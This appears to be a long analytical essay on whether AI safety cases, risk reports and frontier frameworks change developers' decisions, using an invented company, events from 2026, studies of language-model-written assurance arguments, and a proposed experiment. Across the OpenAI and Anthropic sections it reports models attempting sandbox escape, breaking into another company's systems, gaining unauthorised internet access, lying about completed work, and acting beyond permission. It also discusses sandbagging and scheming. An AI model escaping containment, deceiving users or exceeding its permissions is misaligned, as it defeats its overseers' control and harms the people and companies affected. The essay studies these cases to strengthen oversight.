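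Structured modelling probably had some influence on OpenAI's decision to reclassify persuasion. The company says it uses a structured risk assessment to decide where a capability belongs, and applying set criteria makes people give reasons. But OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which criterion persuasion failed, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the criteria before or after making the decision.

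Requiring a risk to be measurable can also exclude sandbagging, even though sandbagging would make the tests for all the tracked capabilities unreliable. It is hard to measure because a model that does it well looks like a weak model. OpenAI has sensibly said it was working on threat models and tests for the research group, but until they exist, a developer has to rely on test scores that sandbagging could have distorted.

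### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's 2026 policy connects its risk reports to decisions, but most of the changes documented in METR's reviews were to the reports themselves. METR finished reviewing the section on automated research months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so the review could not have affected the release. It could still have affected other decisions, such as whether to restrict the model or what evidence to collect about the next one. But a report is more useful before the release if that is the decision with the most at stake.

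Because the reports weigh benefits against risks, as Alder's calculation does, a bad finding doesn't stop a release by itself. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic released the model. That may have been the right decision, since an attempt in a test isn't a successful escape, and customers may benefit greatly from the model. But readers would need a published limit, chosen before the test, to know whether a rate of 5% or 15% would have stopped the release.

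Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for new advanced models by six weeks. The delay is hard to attribute to a risk report. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said it decided this independently of any security incidents. A risk assessment may have persuaded the company's leaders, but they may also have wanted to set an example, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing laws on the pace of AI development.

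### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on some of its most capable models several times in 2026, and in each case it gave at least part of the reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When employees began to use it, it failed in new ways that the existing tests, which were meant to find such problems, had missed. OpenAI paused access, with good reason, and used the failures to build new tests. It also improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before it restored limited access.

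The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, from a test environment that OpenAI had wrongly assumed would contain them. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) connects these measures to the incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

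OpenAI's handling of Astra is probably the best example so far of a threat model changing what a developer does. OpenAI had decided in advance that a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached that level, and then extended a monitoring requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Under this requirement, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a possible problem. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the computation it covers, and it took on this expense before it knew for certain that Astra had reached the Critical level.

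The training pause is harder to credit to the framework, because any company whose agents had just broken into another company would probably have stopped to check its security, whatever its policy required. The framework may still have affected how long OpenAI paused and which work it allowed to resume first.

An event also prompted the next pause. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that training resumed on 1 October with tighter controls and without internet access. Three weeks later, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's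 internal systems. If OpenAI had waited, it might have learned about these before resuming, though nobody has shown that they would have justified a longer pause.

A safety case could have included the claim that a model in training can't reach the internet. A good reviewer would have asked how anyone knew this, and someone might then have found the misconfiguration. But an engineer could also have sincerely answered that the network blocked all outside connections. OpenAI now tests the claim more directly by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries, and contact agents that its security measures should keep separate.

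The company has also made it easier to act on an alarm. IT之家 describes a system called Control Room that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Engineers built it into the systems that run the models, so research teams don't need to build their own off switches. Fast shutdown makes alerts more useful, because an alert about an agent breaking into a server does little good if stopping the agent takes until the next morning. Control Room doesn't help anyone detect the danger in the first place.

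### Safety cases after the pauses

OpenAI was still keeping its most capable models out of training when it published its September guidelines on safety cases, so its interest in safety cases seems to have come partly from the incidents. The guidelines can't have caused the earlier pauses, though they may affect later ones.

Some of the guidelines tie a finding to an action in advance. The Indian Express reports that they call for developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set specific thresholds that block further progress. They also call for live monitoring that alerts someone on call and automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm. This is like Alder's chief executive agreeing to respect an alarm before she knows whether it will go off. She is less likely to find reasons to overrule it if she has already committed to respecting it and the run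 pauses automatically.

Mowshowitz's summary of the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also lists recorded dissents, in the form of premortems, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run doesn't belong to one level of management. More vetoes would make it more likely that someone acts on a real alarm, but also on a false one. Alder loses 5 units when it cancels a good release and 95 when it releases a flawed one, so it could accept up to 19 unnecessary cancellations for every flawed release it prevented. The extra vetoes are harder to justify for small decisions, where a mistake does little harm and staff have to wait for many people to agree.

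Mowshowitz would also count a model's intended or attempted misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard prevents it. This would help with the shortage of feedback about rare catastrophes, because developers would have many more cases to learn from. It could also give them a reason to investigate the intention before the safeguard fails.

In its November account of its safety cases, OpenAI said that it also required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said these requirements slow down its releases but give it more confidence to proceed. Slower releases would be an effect on decisions, but it is unclear how much of the delay comes from safety cases. A company that had only rebuilt its sandboxes and expanded its monitoring would also have slowed down. OpenAI is also describing its own conduct, at a time when it has good reason to look careful.

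David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, gives a less favourable account. He wrote the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, so he was well placed to see whether such documents changed anything. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes an essay he published on 3 October, after leaving the company. He blamed OpenAI's culture rather than missing rules, and wrote that sprinting from launch to launch left too little room for care. California's attorney general has since made a similar accusation in a lawsuit, according to ITPro. Robinson's essay is one person's account and predates most of the November changes. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

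The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports another change that could matter more than any document. People whose job is to assess these risks can keep raising a finding until someone deals with it. If they have moved to product teams, they may have more influence on everyday design but find it harder to oppose a launch their own manager wants.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

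In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, as it didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It would also continue with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even if this might be unsafe.

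In this case, tests clearly changed a release decision. OpenAI's staff learned something from them, and the company cancelled a planned launch, giving the results as its reason. But a developer can compare a new model's scores with the old model's without writing a safety case, and the guidelines OpenAI published that week are about training, not release. A threat model may have helped OpenAI decide which behaviour to test for and how bad a result had to be to stop the launch. That would be a real contribution, but outsiders could not easily identify it.

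The decision also has an ordinary commercial explanation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it on television as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Few customers want an assistant that lies about whether it has done the work. Safety and commercial interest both favoured holding the model back, so the decision doesn't show which OpenAI would have put first if they had conflicted. They are more likely to conflict when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. For example, a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks might be useful to Alder's customers but disastrous for companies that criminals attack with it.

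OpenAI also seems to have given up fairly little with this decision. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training. In Alder's case, a release worth only 1 unit instead of 5 stops being worthwhile once the probability of a flaw passes 1%, so even quite weak evidence should be enough to stop it. OpenAI might respond differently to the same test results if it had gone a year without a new model and was losing customers to a competitor.

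### The dispute over competitive pressure

Competition can change the right answer to Alder's calculation, even if the chief executive is careful and honest. After an alarm, there is a 17% chance of a flaw, and releasing the model has an expected value of about −12. Now suppose a rival is about to release a similar model with the same flaw. Half of the damage will happen whatever Alder does, so its own release would add only 50 units of harm. It will also lose customers if it waits, which makes the release worth 10 units instead of 5. The expected value of releasing the model after an alarm is now positive:

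10 − 0.172 × 50 = 1.4

The chief executive releases the model, as she would have done without an alarm, so the analysis is worth nothing to her. If the rival's chief executive expects Alder to release its model, he may reason the same way, and both companies will ignore alarms that each would have acted on if it had no rival.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly matching its least careful competitor. But the condition on overall risk is easier to meet when a dangerous model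 is already available, because each further release then seems to add less risk.

A common standard would remove much of the problem, since Alder would no longer lose customers by heeding an alarm if its rival had to do the same. In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements in the US. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a later proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. According to InfoCom, they left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

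Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that safety cases will restrain developers without such enforcement. If very capable AI arrives within about four years, he expects that companies won't be able to write high-assurance safety cases, because they would need far better protection against hackers and scheming models than they are likely to have. He also thinks such a company would be unlikely to slow down on its own. He thinks safety cases with a lower standard might have some influence, but expects it to be small, especially at less responsible companies.

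Greenblatt also worries about the tests that researchers design for safety cases. If a test indicates safety, the developer will cite it, but if it indicates danger, people may not act any differently, as when a chief executive releases the model whatever her engineer finds. Greenblatt would prefer researchers to produce evidence of danger that other people can understand, and companies to publish risk reports. A report that doesn't change the developer's plans can still change what a government or a customer does. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, similarly thinks AI safety researchers concentrate too much on scenarios with enough political will for expensive precautions.

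Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 proposal and the example case about misuse, agrees that risk reports are more practical for now because they take less work than safety cases and restrict development less. But he expects most of the value of safety cases to come from making researchers think more clearly. Working on them led him to consider failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use, and to look for ways to deal with them. If he is right, a safety case that never stops a launch can still change what researchers work on next, and that change doesn't require giving up customers.

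Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made the main argument for starting with imperfect versions. He was writing about if-then commitments, in which a company promises to add safeguards, or to stop, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. He accepted that early commitments would be rough, but thought companies should adopt them anyway and improve them through use, because AI may not leave time for the decades that other industries took to develop their standards. On this view, even a commitment that wouldn't survive strong competitive pressure today can be useful, because it gives companies practice and regulators something to build on.

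The events of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI's Critical threshold was an early if-then commitment, and the company took precautions when a model seemed to be reaching it. OpenAI also accepted what it described as a competitive disadvantage when it stopped its most capable models in September, without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of Greenblatt's view, in which a developer never gives up anything for safety. But the two training pauses lasted only two weeks and 11 days, and both followed incidents that the company could hardly have ignored. OpenAI then resumed training while still describing full safety cases as an aspiration, which is roughly what Greenblatt expected. Better evidence that safety cases can constrain developers would be a company stopping an expensive release because of a gap in its safety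 case, with no incident to force the decision and a rival close behind.

Robinson's criticism also applies to part of Karnofsky's defence. OpenAI has relied on what it calls iterative deployment, learning from problems that appear in use and improving its safeguards. Asianet Newsable reports that Robinson thinks this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the industry can no longer accept them. Whether imperfect safety cases are a good place to start depends partly on how bad those failures are. OpenAI was able to close the gap that its model found in September and resume training 11 days later, but a developer can't learn in this way from a failure it doesn't recover from.

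## What the document is worth without the work of building it

A company can have a safety case that none of its staff have thought through, because the argument came from a language model, a contractor or a template. It can also do all the thinking without producing anything an outsider could read. Few companies will be at either extreme, but imagining both helps to separate the value of the work from the value of the document.

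*Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases* (Habli and Kelly, 2007) similarly distinguishes a safety case from the diagram that depicts its argument and the report that presents it. The quality of a safety case depends mainly on its reasoning and on whether people can trust its evidence, so Alder could redraw its tree of claims more neatly without becoming any safer.

Suppose Alder had sent its test reports to a contractor from the start. The contractor would probably have produced a document that looked like the engineer's, with much the same three supporting claims and the same drill. But nobody would have questioned the drill, and the night-time alerts would still be going unread. The Nimrod's safety case, which a contractor partly wrote, also left its most important hazard unresolved.

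### What language models can write and check

Automating safety cases is attractive because writing them can take a lot of work. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), large cases can take months to write, and one for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence for NASA that language models can do this work. They found 14 works, eight of which reported a study of how well the models did. In some studies, researchers asked a model about notation, such as whether one claim can have several others below it. The answers are in online manuals, so a good score doesn't show that a model can judge an argument.

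In other studies, researchers checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. One group asked a model for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and reported that it completely identified more than half of them. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples in such studies came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model might have reproduced them from its training data. They add that the examples were small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires. They conclude that there is no evidence that models can do this for full safety arguments in any field.

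They also give an example of a fluent text that gets its subject wrong. Someone searched Google for safety cases for PES, which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. The AI-written overview summarized claims, arguments and evidence passably, but it defined PES as personal protective equipment and ended by discussing masks and gloves.

Newer models would probably do better on all of these tests, but part of Graydon and Lehman's argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. Someone still has to check the output, which is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. A better model might even make checking harder. A mistake like the masks and gloves prompts readers to look more closely, but they may stop looking if they find no mistakes in the first 50 pages.

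Graydon and Lehman doubt that automation would save much, because the hard part is the thinking and "you can't automate it away". This seems too strong. Handling 400 supporting documents is a lot of work in itself, and a model may well find a flaw that an engineer missed. But it can't understand the safety case on the chief executive's behalf. Graydon and Lehman also suggest comparing language models with cheaper alternatives. If a model is useful because it has learned common defeaters, a company could give its engineers a checklist of those defeaters and let them do the thinking.

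*People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes the struggle that helps people understand a system from the labour of dealing with long, complicated documents. Bloomfield wants to judge automation by its effect on each. But one task can involve both, and he notes that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". For example, Alder's engineer might open the drill report only to copy out the date, and notice that the drill began at two in the afternoon.

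He also reports two small experiments. In the first, Gemini Pro converted 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form, roughly a subject, a verb and an object, so that software could reason about them. It then translated each result back into English for comparison with the original. About 35% of the claims matched directly and 52% kept their meaning with minor differences, but 13% lost or changed meaning. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities".

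A loss like this could ruin Alder's second supporting claim, that staff close an attacker's account before the break-in is complete. If the conversion dropped everything after "account", the converted claim would be true even if staff closed the account the next morning. Turning the claim back into English would probably reveal the omission. But Bloomfield warns that this check can miss a mistake in the first conversion if the model carries it consistently into the second.

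In the second experiment, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro looked for defeaters to the claims in a report on an engineering project, and Bloomfield used the overlap between their lists to estimate how many defeaters there were altogether. Suppose one model lists 30 doubts about Alder's case and another lists 20, with 10 on both lists. The second model found a third of the first model's doubts, so perhaps it finds a third of all doubts, which would make 60:

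30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 different doubts, so about 20 would still be missing from both. Bloomfield's own lists suggested a total of about 70, though he calls the exercise speculative. The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, but models that learned from similar text will often miss the same things, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

The models missed the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though they found its general type. He could tell because he had his own view of what mattered. An engineer who began with the models' lists might never form her own view. Bloomfield found that the exchange helped him understand the case, but he warns that searching for defeaters this way can displace actual thinking and is "somewhat addictive". Alder's engineer should therefore write her own list first.

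Researchers have also tried language models as reviewers. *LLMs as Judges* tested four models against formal review criteria, and human reviewers still had to refine the results. Two papers from 2026 automate further steps. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* covers writing cases to show compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* covers grading the doubts that models raise. A company that combined these tools could have one model write the case, a second raise doubts about it and a third pick out the doubts that deserve attention, and the engineer might do no more than sign the result.

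### What a template saves

A template leaves more of the work to people. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a set of reusable ones from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They classify claims, arguments and evidence into types, then show how to combine them for four problems that often come up with AI:

- Developers discover what a system can do only by testing it.
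- Nobody has a correct answer to compare its outputs with, so developers have to argue that it is no worse than what people use now.
- The system keeps changing after its release.
- Someone has to decide whether a risk is below a threshold.

The second problem applies to Alder's claim that any help the model still gives is no more useful than free tools already online. A good template would make the engineer name the tools and explain why they are a fair comparison. She might then notice that the free tools have improved since the trial, or that attackers combine them with Alder's model. Common categories would also help a regulator comparing several companies, since Lee and colleagues note that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's.

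Whether a template saves effort or replaces thought depends on what is already filled in. If it contains only the question "why would an attacker do no better than your testers?", the engineer still has to think about how Alder paid the testers. She can skip that thinking if the template already contains the claim "the testers were at least as capable as realistic attackers", because she only has to leave it in. A template with the claim filled in is quicker to use and looks more finished.

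Lee and colleagues also envisage software that updates the safety case automatically after each round of design or testing. This would be useful because Alder's model may change every few weeks and an outdated case can mislead people. But with automatic updates, people have one less reason to reread the argument. The software could replace last month's test score with this month's without anyone asking whether the test still resembles what attackers do.

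### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Barrett and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper on understanding, think this is becoming less reliable, because developers are in a hurry and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody understands. They propose that the person who makes the decision should also show that she understands four things:

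- the safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence
- the system and its surroundings
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- the choice of that decision over the alternatives

Failing on the last one can make the others irrelevant. For example, Alder's chief executive might understand everything about releasing the model to the public with safeguards but never have considered selling it only to verified security firms.

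She should be able to do five things for each of the four. These tasks for Alder are adapted from tests by Barrett and colleagues.

| Ability | A task for Alder's chief executive |
|---|---|
| Reason | Work out, without the document, why the testers' results support the claim about attackers. |
| Explain | Explain the argument to someone who hasn't read it and who then has to repeat it. |
| Predict | Name the claims that would weaken if half of the monitoring staff left. |
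| Challenge | Find a mistake that a colleague has planted in the case. |
| Revise | Describe what Alder would have to change if the drill results proved unreliable. |

She doesn't have to understand everything herself, but when she relies on a colleague, she has to record why that trust is justified. She also lists what she doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. If only the filter's error rate matters, she may not need to understand how the filter works. If she doesn't know where the error rate came from, she has to find out, justify relying on someone who does, or not decide. Barrett and colleagues leave open how to justify a long chain of trust, in which a chief executive relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

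### The RobotCorp trial

Four people tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and from Bloomfield, who developed it. They played the staff of RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

The team began with Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, but it was of little use to them. The argument covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight of its systems, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The argument also had serious defeaters that the team could not resolve.

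The team therefore changed the plan to let only the engineers who write product code use the agent, and to add controls, including physical limits on the robots that no software could override. The team also replaced an assumption it had inherited, that oversight good enough for human employees is good enough for AI, with a testable claim about the share of deliberately planted bad changes that code review catches. Four of the ten doubts about oversight then no longer applied, because all four were about whether a human reviewer could outsmart the agent.

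RobotCorp's decision also changed, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering the evidence that a later deployment decision would need. Barrett and colleagues call the method "generative", meaning that the analysis changed the system and the decision as well as the argument. They consider this their main finding.

The trial is a good example of work that a finished document could not replace, but its benefits may not have come from the new method. According to its log, the team narrowed the decision and added controls after reviewing Google DeepMind's case, before it reached most of the steps that the method adds to an ordinary safety case. The clearest benefit of an added step came from comparing RobotCorp's case with British government guidance on employees who betray their employers. The comparison showed that the case had overlooked the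 possibility that an agent could manipulate staff or help an outsider get in, but the team had no time to follow up on either risk. The team also didn't work out what postponing deployment would cost RobotCorp, so the trial doesn't show whether a company under commercial pressure would settle for the narrower decision.

The team learned from writing the statements of understanding, even though its members had built the case. The top claim set a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. The decision depended on that limit, but one statement recorded no understanding at all of where it came from. This was because nobody had derived the figure, according to the team's list of defeaters. A reader who admits to not following a step may therefore have found a gap in the argument.

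Barrett and colleagues did not try their tests on any real decision-maker, so nobody knows whether a busy executive would agree to 15 minutes of hostile questioning, or whether those who passed would decide better. Each team member also covered only one of the four, but a real decision-maker would have to understand them all.

The second scenario was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The team split it into four claims: superintelligence is reachable with current techniques, it would not share human goals, it would overpower human oversight, and the first failure would be final. The team noticed that the book's policy proposal also depends on two claims that the book argues for less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. This analysis was only a sketch, so it suggests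 that the method can organise a very uncertain argument, but it isn't evidence that the method helps anyone understand the argument better.

RobotCorp's agent would also produce some of the material people use to judge its safety, such as tests and descriptions of its changes. In its case, the team gives this material no weight until something independent confirms it, and reviewers first read a change without the agent's explanation. Alder would need a similar rule if its engineer used the new model to help write the case for its own release.

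### What outsiders can do with the document

Suppose that Alder's team has done the thinking but left only scattered notes. The engineer found the gap in the monitoring, so software now suspends suspicious accounts at night, which protects people whether or not anyone reads about it. A year later, after she has left, the customer service team asks to switch the software off at weekends because it keeps locking out honest customers. Nobody remembers that a claim about attackers depends on the software.

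*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* gives two uses for a safety case: helping developers to manage safety and helping regulators to evaluate it. The second use requires a written document. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017), in *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*, also describe such cases as a way to open the justification to review. A board or an auditor could interview the engineers instead, but would depend on the memory and goodwill of the people it is checking. Anthropic dropped an assumption between 2025 and 2026, and METR could notice this because both versions were in writing.

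Customers who build products on a model need documents too. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that a company putting a language model in a car has to show that it is safe in that particular vehicle, although an AI lab developed it for general use. Barrett and colleagues recommend that labs supply a safety case for the model as a component, as suppliers do in other industries, and found that frontier developers don't currently do this. The case would list the conditions under which its claims hold, the known ways the model fails, and test results that customers could use in their own arguments. Alder's case covers only its own service, so a hospital that ran the model on its own computers could not rely on the claim about account monitoring.

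Outsiders can get some value even from a document that a language model wrote. If Alder publishes a claim that staff read every alert within ten minutes, an inspector can test it with an unannounced drill, and others can hold Alder to it. But a company that hasn't thought about the claim is less likely to know whether it is true, so the inspector may find out before the company does.

### What laws and codes require

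Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before approval. The rules for frontier AI require less. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act. OpenAI describes three main duties.

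| Document | Rule | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Both | Describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic or "systemic" risks, and reviews the framework at least every 12 months. |
| Model report, or "transparency report" in California | Both | Records the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards for a particular model. |
| Updated model report | EU code | Revises the report if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and checks every six months whether an update is due. |

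This is one company's reading of its obligations, and it covers only very large harms. OpenAI includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A break-in that costs one company $2 million falls far below that threshold.

The six-monthly check also has exceptions. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one. But Alder's model could become more dangerous without changing if someone published a new jailbreak. If somebody notices, the duty to revise the report when its reasoning fails should cover this.

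Under OpenAI's framework, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes. They don't build the models, so they probably depend heavily on documents, but the framework includes no test of whether they understand them. A company could therefore produce every document on time and still have directors who couldn't explain why a model was safe.

The list of conditions that would invalidate OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk is useful even to outsiders who didn't help write it. If Alder listed "a jailbreak that works on most accounts becomes public", a regulator or customer who found such a jailbreak on a forum could ask what Alder had done about it. Alder would have to answer even if the engineer who wrote the list had left.

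## How to measure the process and the document separately

Alder's engineer found the unread alert while she was working on a safety case, but she might have found it anyway. Her colleague could have asked the same awkward question about the drill over lunch. Alder can't check, because it can't observe what would have happened without the safety case. Finding out would require comparing many teams that differ only in whether they build a safety case and whether they receive a finished one.

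### Four groups and 20 planted flaws

Suppose researchers put together a folder about an invented release much like Alder's, with a description of the system, test reports, monitoring logs, a staff rota and a launch plan. They plant 20 flaws in it. For example, the rota has nobody on duty on Sunday nights, and the filter settings in the test report are stricter than those in the launch plan. Each team has two working days to study the folder, then fills in a form with the flaws it has found and a recommendation on whether to release the model.

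The researchers draw lots to decide what each team does. Half of the teams build a safety case from the folder, and the other half review the folder however they like. On the second morning, half of each group also receives a finished safety case that another team wrote earlier from the same folder. This example is invented.

| Average number of flaws found, out of 20 | No finished case | Finished case on day two |
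|---|---|---|
| Free-form review | 6 | 9 |
| Building a safety case | 12 | 13 |

The free-form reviewers are the control group. Competent people who spend two days on a folder will find some of its flaws whatever method they use, so the 12 flaws the builders found can't all count in favour of safety cases. Neither the STRIDE experiment nor the New York study had such a group.

The table gives three figures:

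- Process effect: 12 − 6 = 6 flaws
- Document effect: 9 − 6 = 3 flaws
- Interaction: 13 − (6 + 6 + 3) = −2 flaws

The interaction is the difference between the number of flaws teams find when they both build a case and receive a finished one, and the number they would find if the two benefits simply added up. Here, receiving a finished case helped free-form reviewers find three more flaws but helped builders find only one more, so the teams that did both found 13 flaws instead of 15.

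This may have happened because the finished case pointed the builders to flaws they had already found, or because they spent so much of the second day reading that they had less time to build. If the case mostly repeated known flaws, Alder's engineer gains little from reading another team's case, but if the builders ran short of time, Alder should give her longer. Adding a group that gets an extra half-day would help distinguish these explanations.

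The document effect matters more to Alder's chief executive, who reads safety cases but doesn't build them, and the process effect matters more to the engineer. In this example, if a company gave its staff a safety case bought from a contractor instead of having them build their own, they would find three extra flaws instead of six, which is half the benefit.

The researchers would need several finished cases by different writers, or they would only learn how useful one document was. The writers must not be told about the planted flaws, but they may find some. If a writer notices the empty Sunday shift and mentions it, every reader learns about it without having to find it. That is a benefit of the document, but the researchers should count it separately from flaws that readers noticed themselves. The people who mark the forms shouldn't know which group a team was in, and they should also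 count the listed flaws that aren't real.

The teams' recommendations matter as much as the flaws they find. The researchers could prepare one version of the folder with a flaw serious enough to stop the release and another with only minor flaws. A team that always recommends holding the model back would then be wrong half of the time. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can see whether a team learned something, whether this changed its recommendation, and whether the new recommendation was better. If readers of the finished case approve the dangerous release more often than free-form reviewers do, the document has given them false assurance, even if they found more flaws.

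In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Richard Hawkins argues that a better process would improve safety case practice more than new notations and tools would. Researchers could test this by giving one group of builders a new notation and another a better procedure. They could also have some teams correct a case drafted by a language model, and measure how much of the six-flaw benefit remains.

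### How many teams the experiment needs

Some teams will find more flaws than others whatever they do. Suppose the standard deviation within each group is 3 flaws, which means that roughly two-thirds of teams are within 3 flaws of their group's average. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 flaws between two groups, and accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. A standard formula gives the number of teams they need in each group:

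2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ÷ 3² ≈ 16

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The first 3² comes from the standard deviation and the second from the difference. Four groups of 16 make 64 teams. With three people in a team, the experiment would take 384 person-days.

The interaction is harder to detect because it depends on four uncertain averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 3 flaws takes twice as many teams, about 32 per group or 128 altogether. The interaction in the example is only 2 flaws, which would take about 71 teams per group. Five or six teams per group would be enough to detect the process effect of 6 flaws. An experiment with 64 teams could therefore establish that building a case helps, and would have a good chance of showing that reading one does, but it probably would not show whether teams need both.

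Even these numbers may be optimistic, because the STRIDE teams' results varied widely. If the standard deviation were 5 flaws instead of 3, detecting a 3-flaw difference would take 44 teams per group. The researchers could reduce that number by giving every team a short practice folder first and adjusting for how well it did. If practice and final scores had a correlation of 0.7, they would need about half as many teams.

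The study would need fewer teams if each one worked under all four conditions with different folders, much as the Stuttgart students tried three methods on three systems. But a team that has just learned to build a safety case may keep asking what each test result assumes during its free-form review, which would make the control look better than it should.

### The closest study of an AI safety case

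No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind on AI safety cases. Researchers have produced templates and classifications, such as those by Lee and colleagues, but have not compared teams that use them with teams that don't.

The closest thing to a comparison is in an appendix to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each read Google DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts. They then spent six weeks on a structured review and went back to their notes at the end.

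After the first reading, the reviewers' combined notes already contained many of the concerns they later developed in detail, and they had already seen that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, its evaluation and safety assurance spotted more of the problems immediately. This suggests that much of the benefit came from having several knowledgeable people read the case separately, and that the structured work mostly made their doubts more precise.

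The early notes also included a few significant points that the structured review never developed. Two of these were that the case addressed whether the model was able to scheme, not whether it was inclined to, and that it treated this ability as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part. A structured method can also direct people's attention away from good questions.

However, the first reading wasn't a proper control, because the reviewers had finished studying the structured method only a week before. They may have noticed missing assumptions because they had just learned to look for them. The same people also did both reviews, so the second would have had an advantage even without a new method. A future review could fix this without much extra work by having half of the team do both reviews before learning the method.

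The reviewers did report one activity where the process was clearly more useful than its output. Two of them assessed how strongly each test result supported each claim. They found this useful because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but wrote that the outputs were "not directly useful". This is only two people's impression, but anyone who judged the activity by its written results would have concluded that it was a waste of time.

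The tests of a decision-maker's understanding devised by Barrett and colleagues could serve as another outcome in a four-group experiment.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

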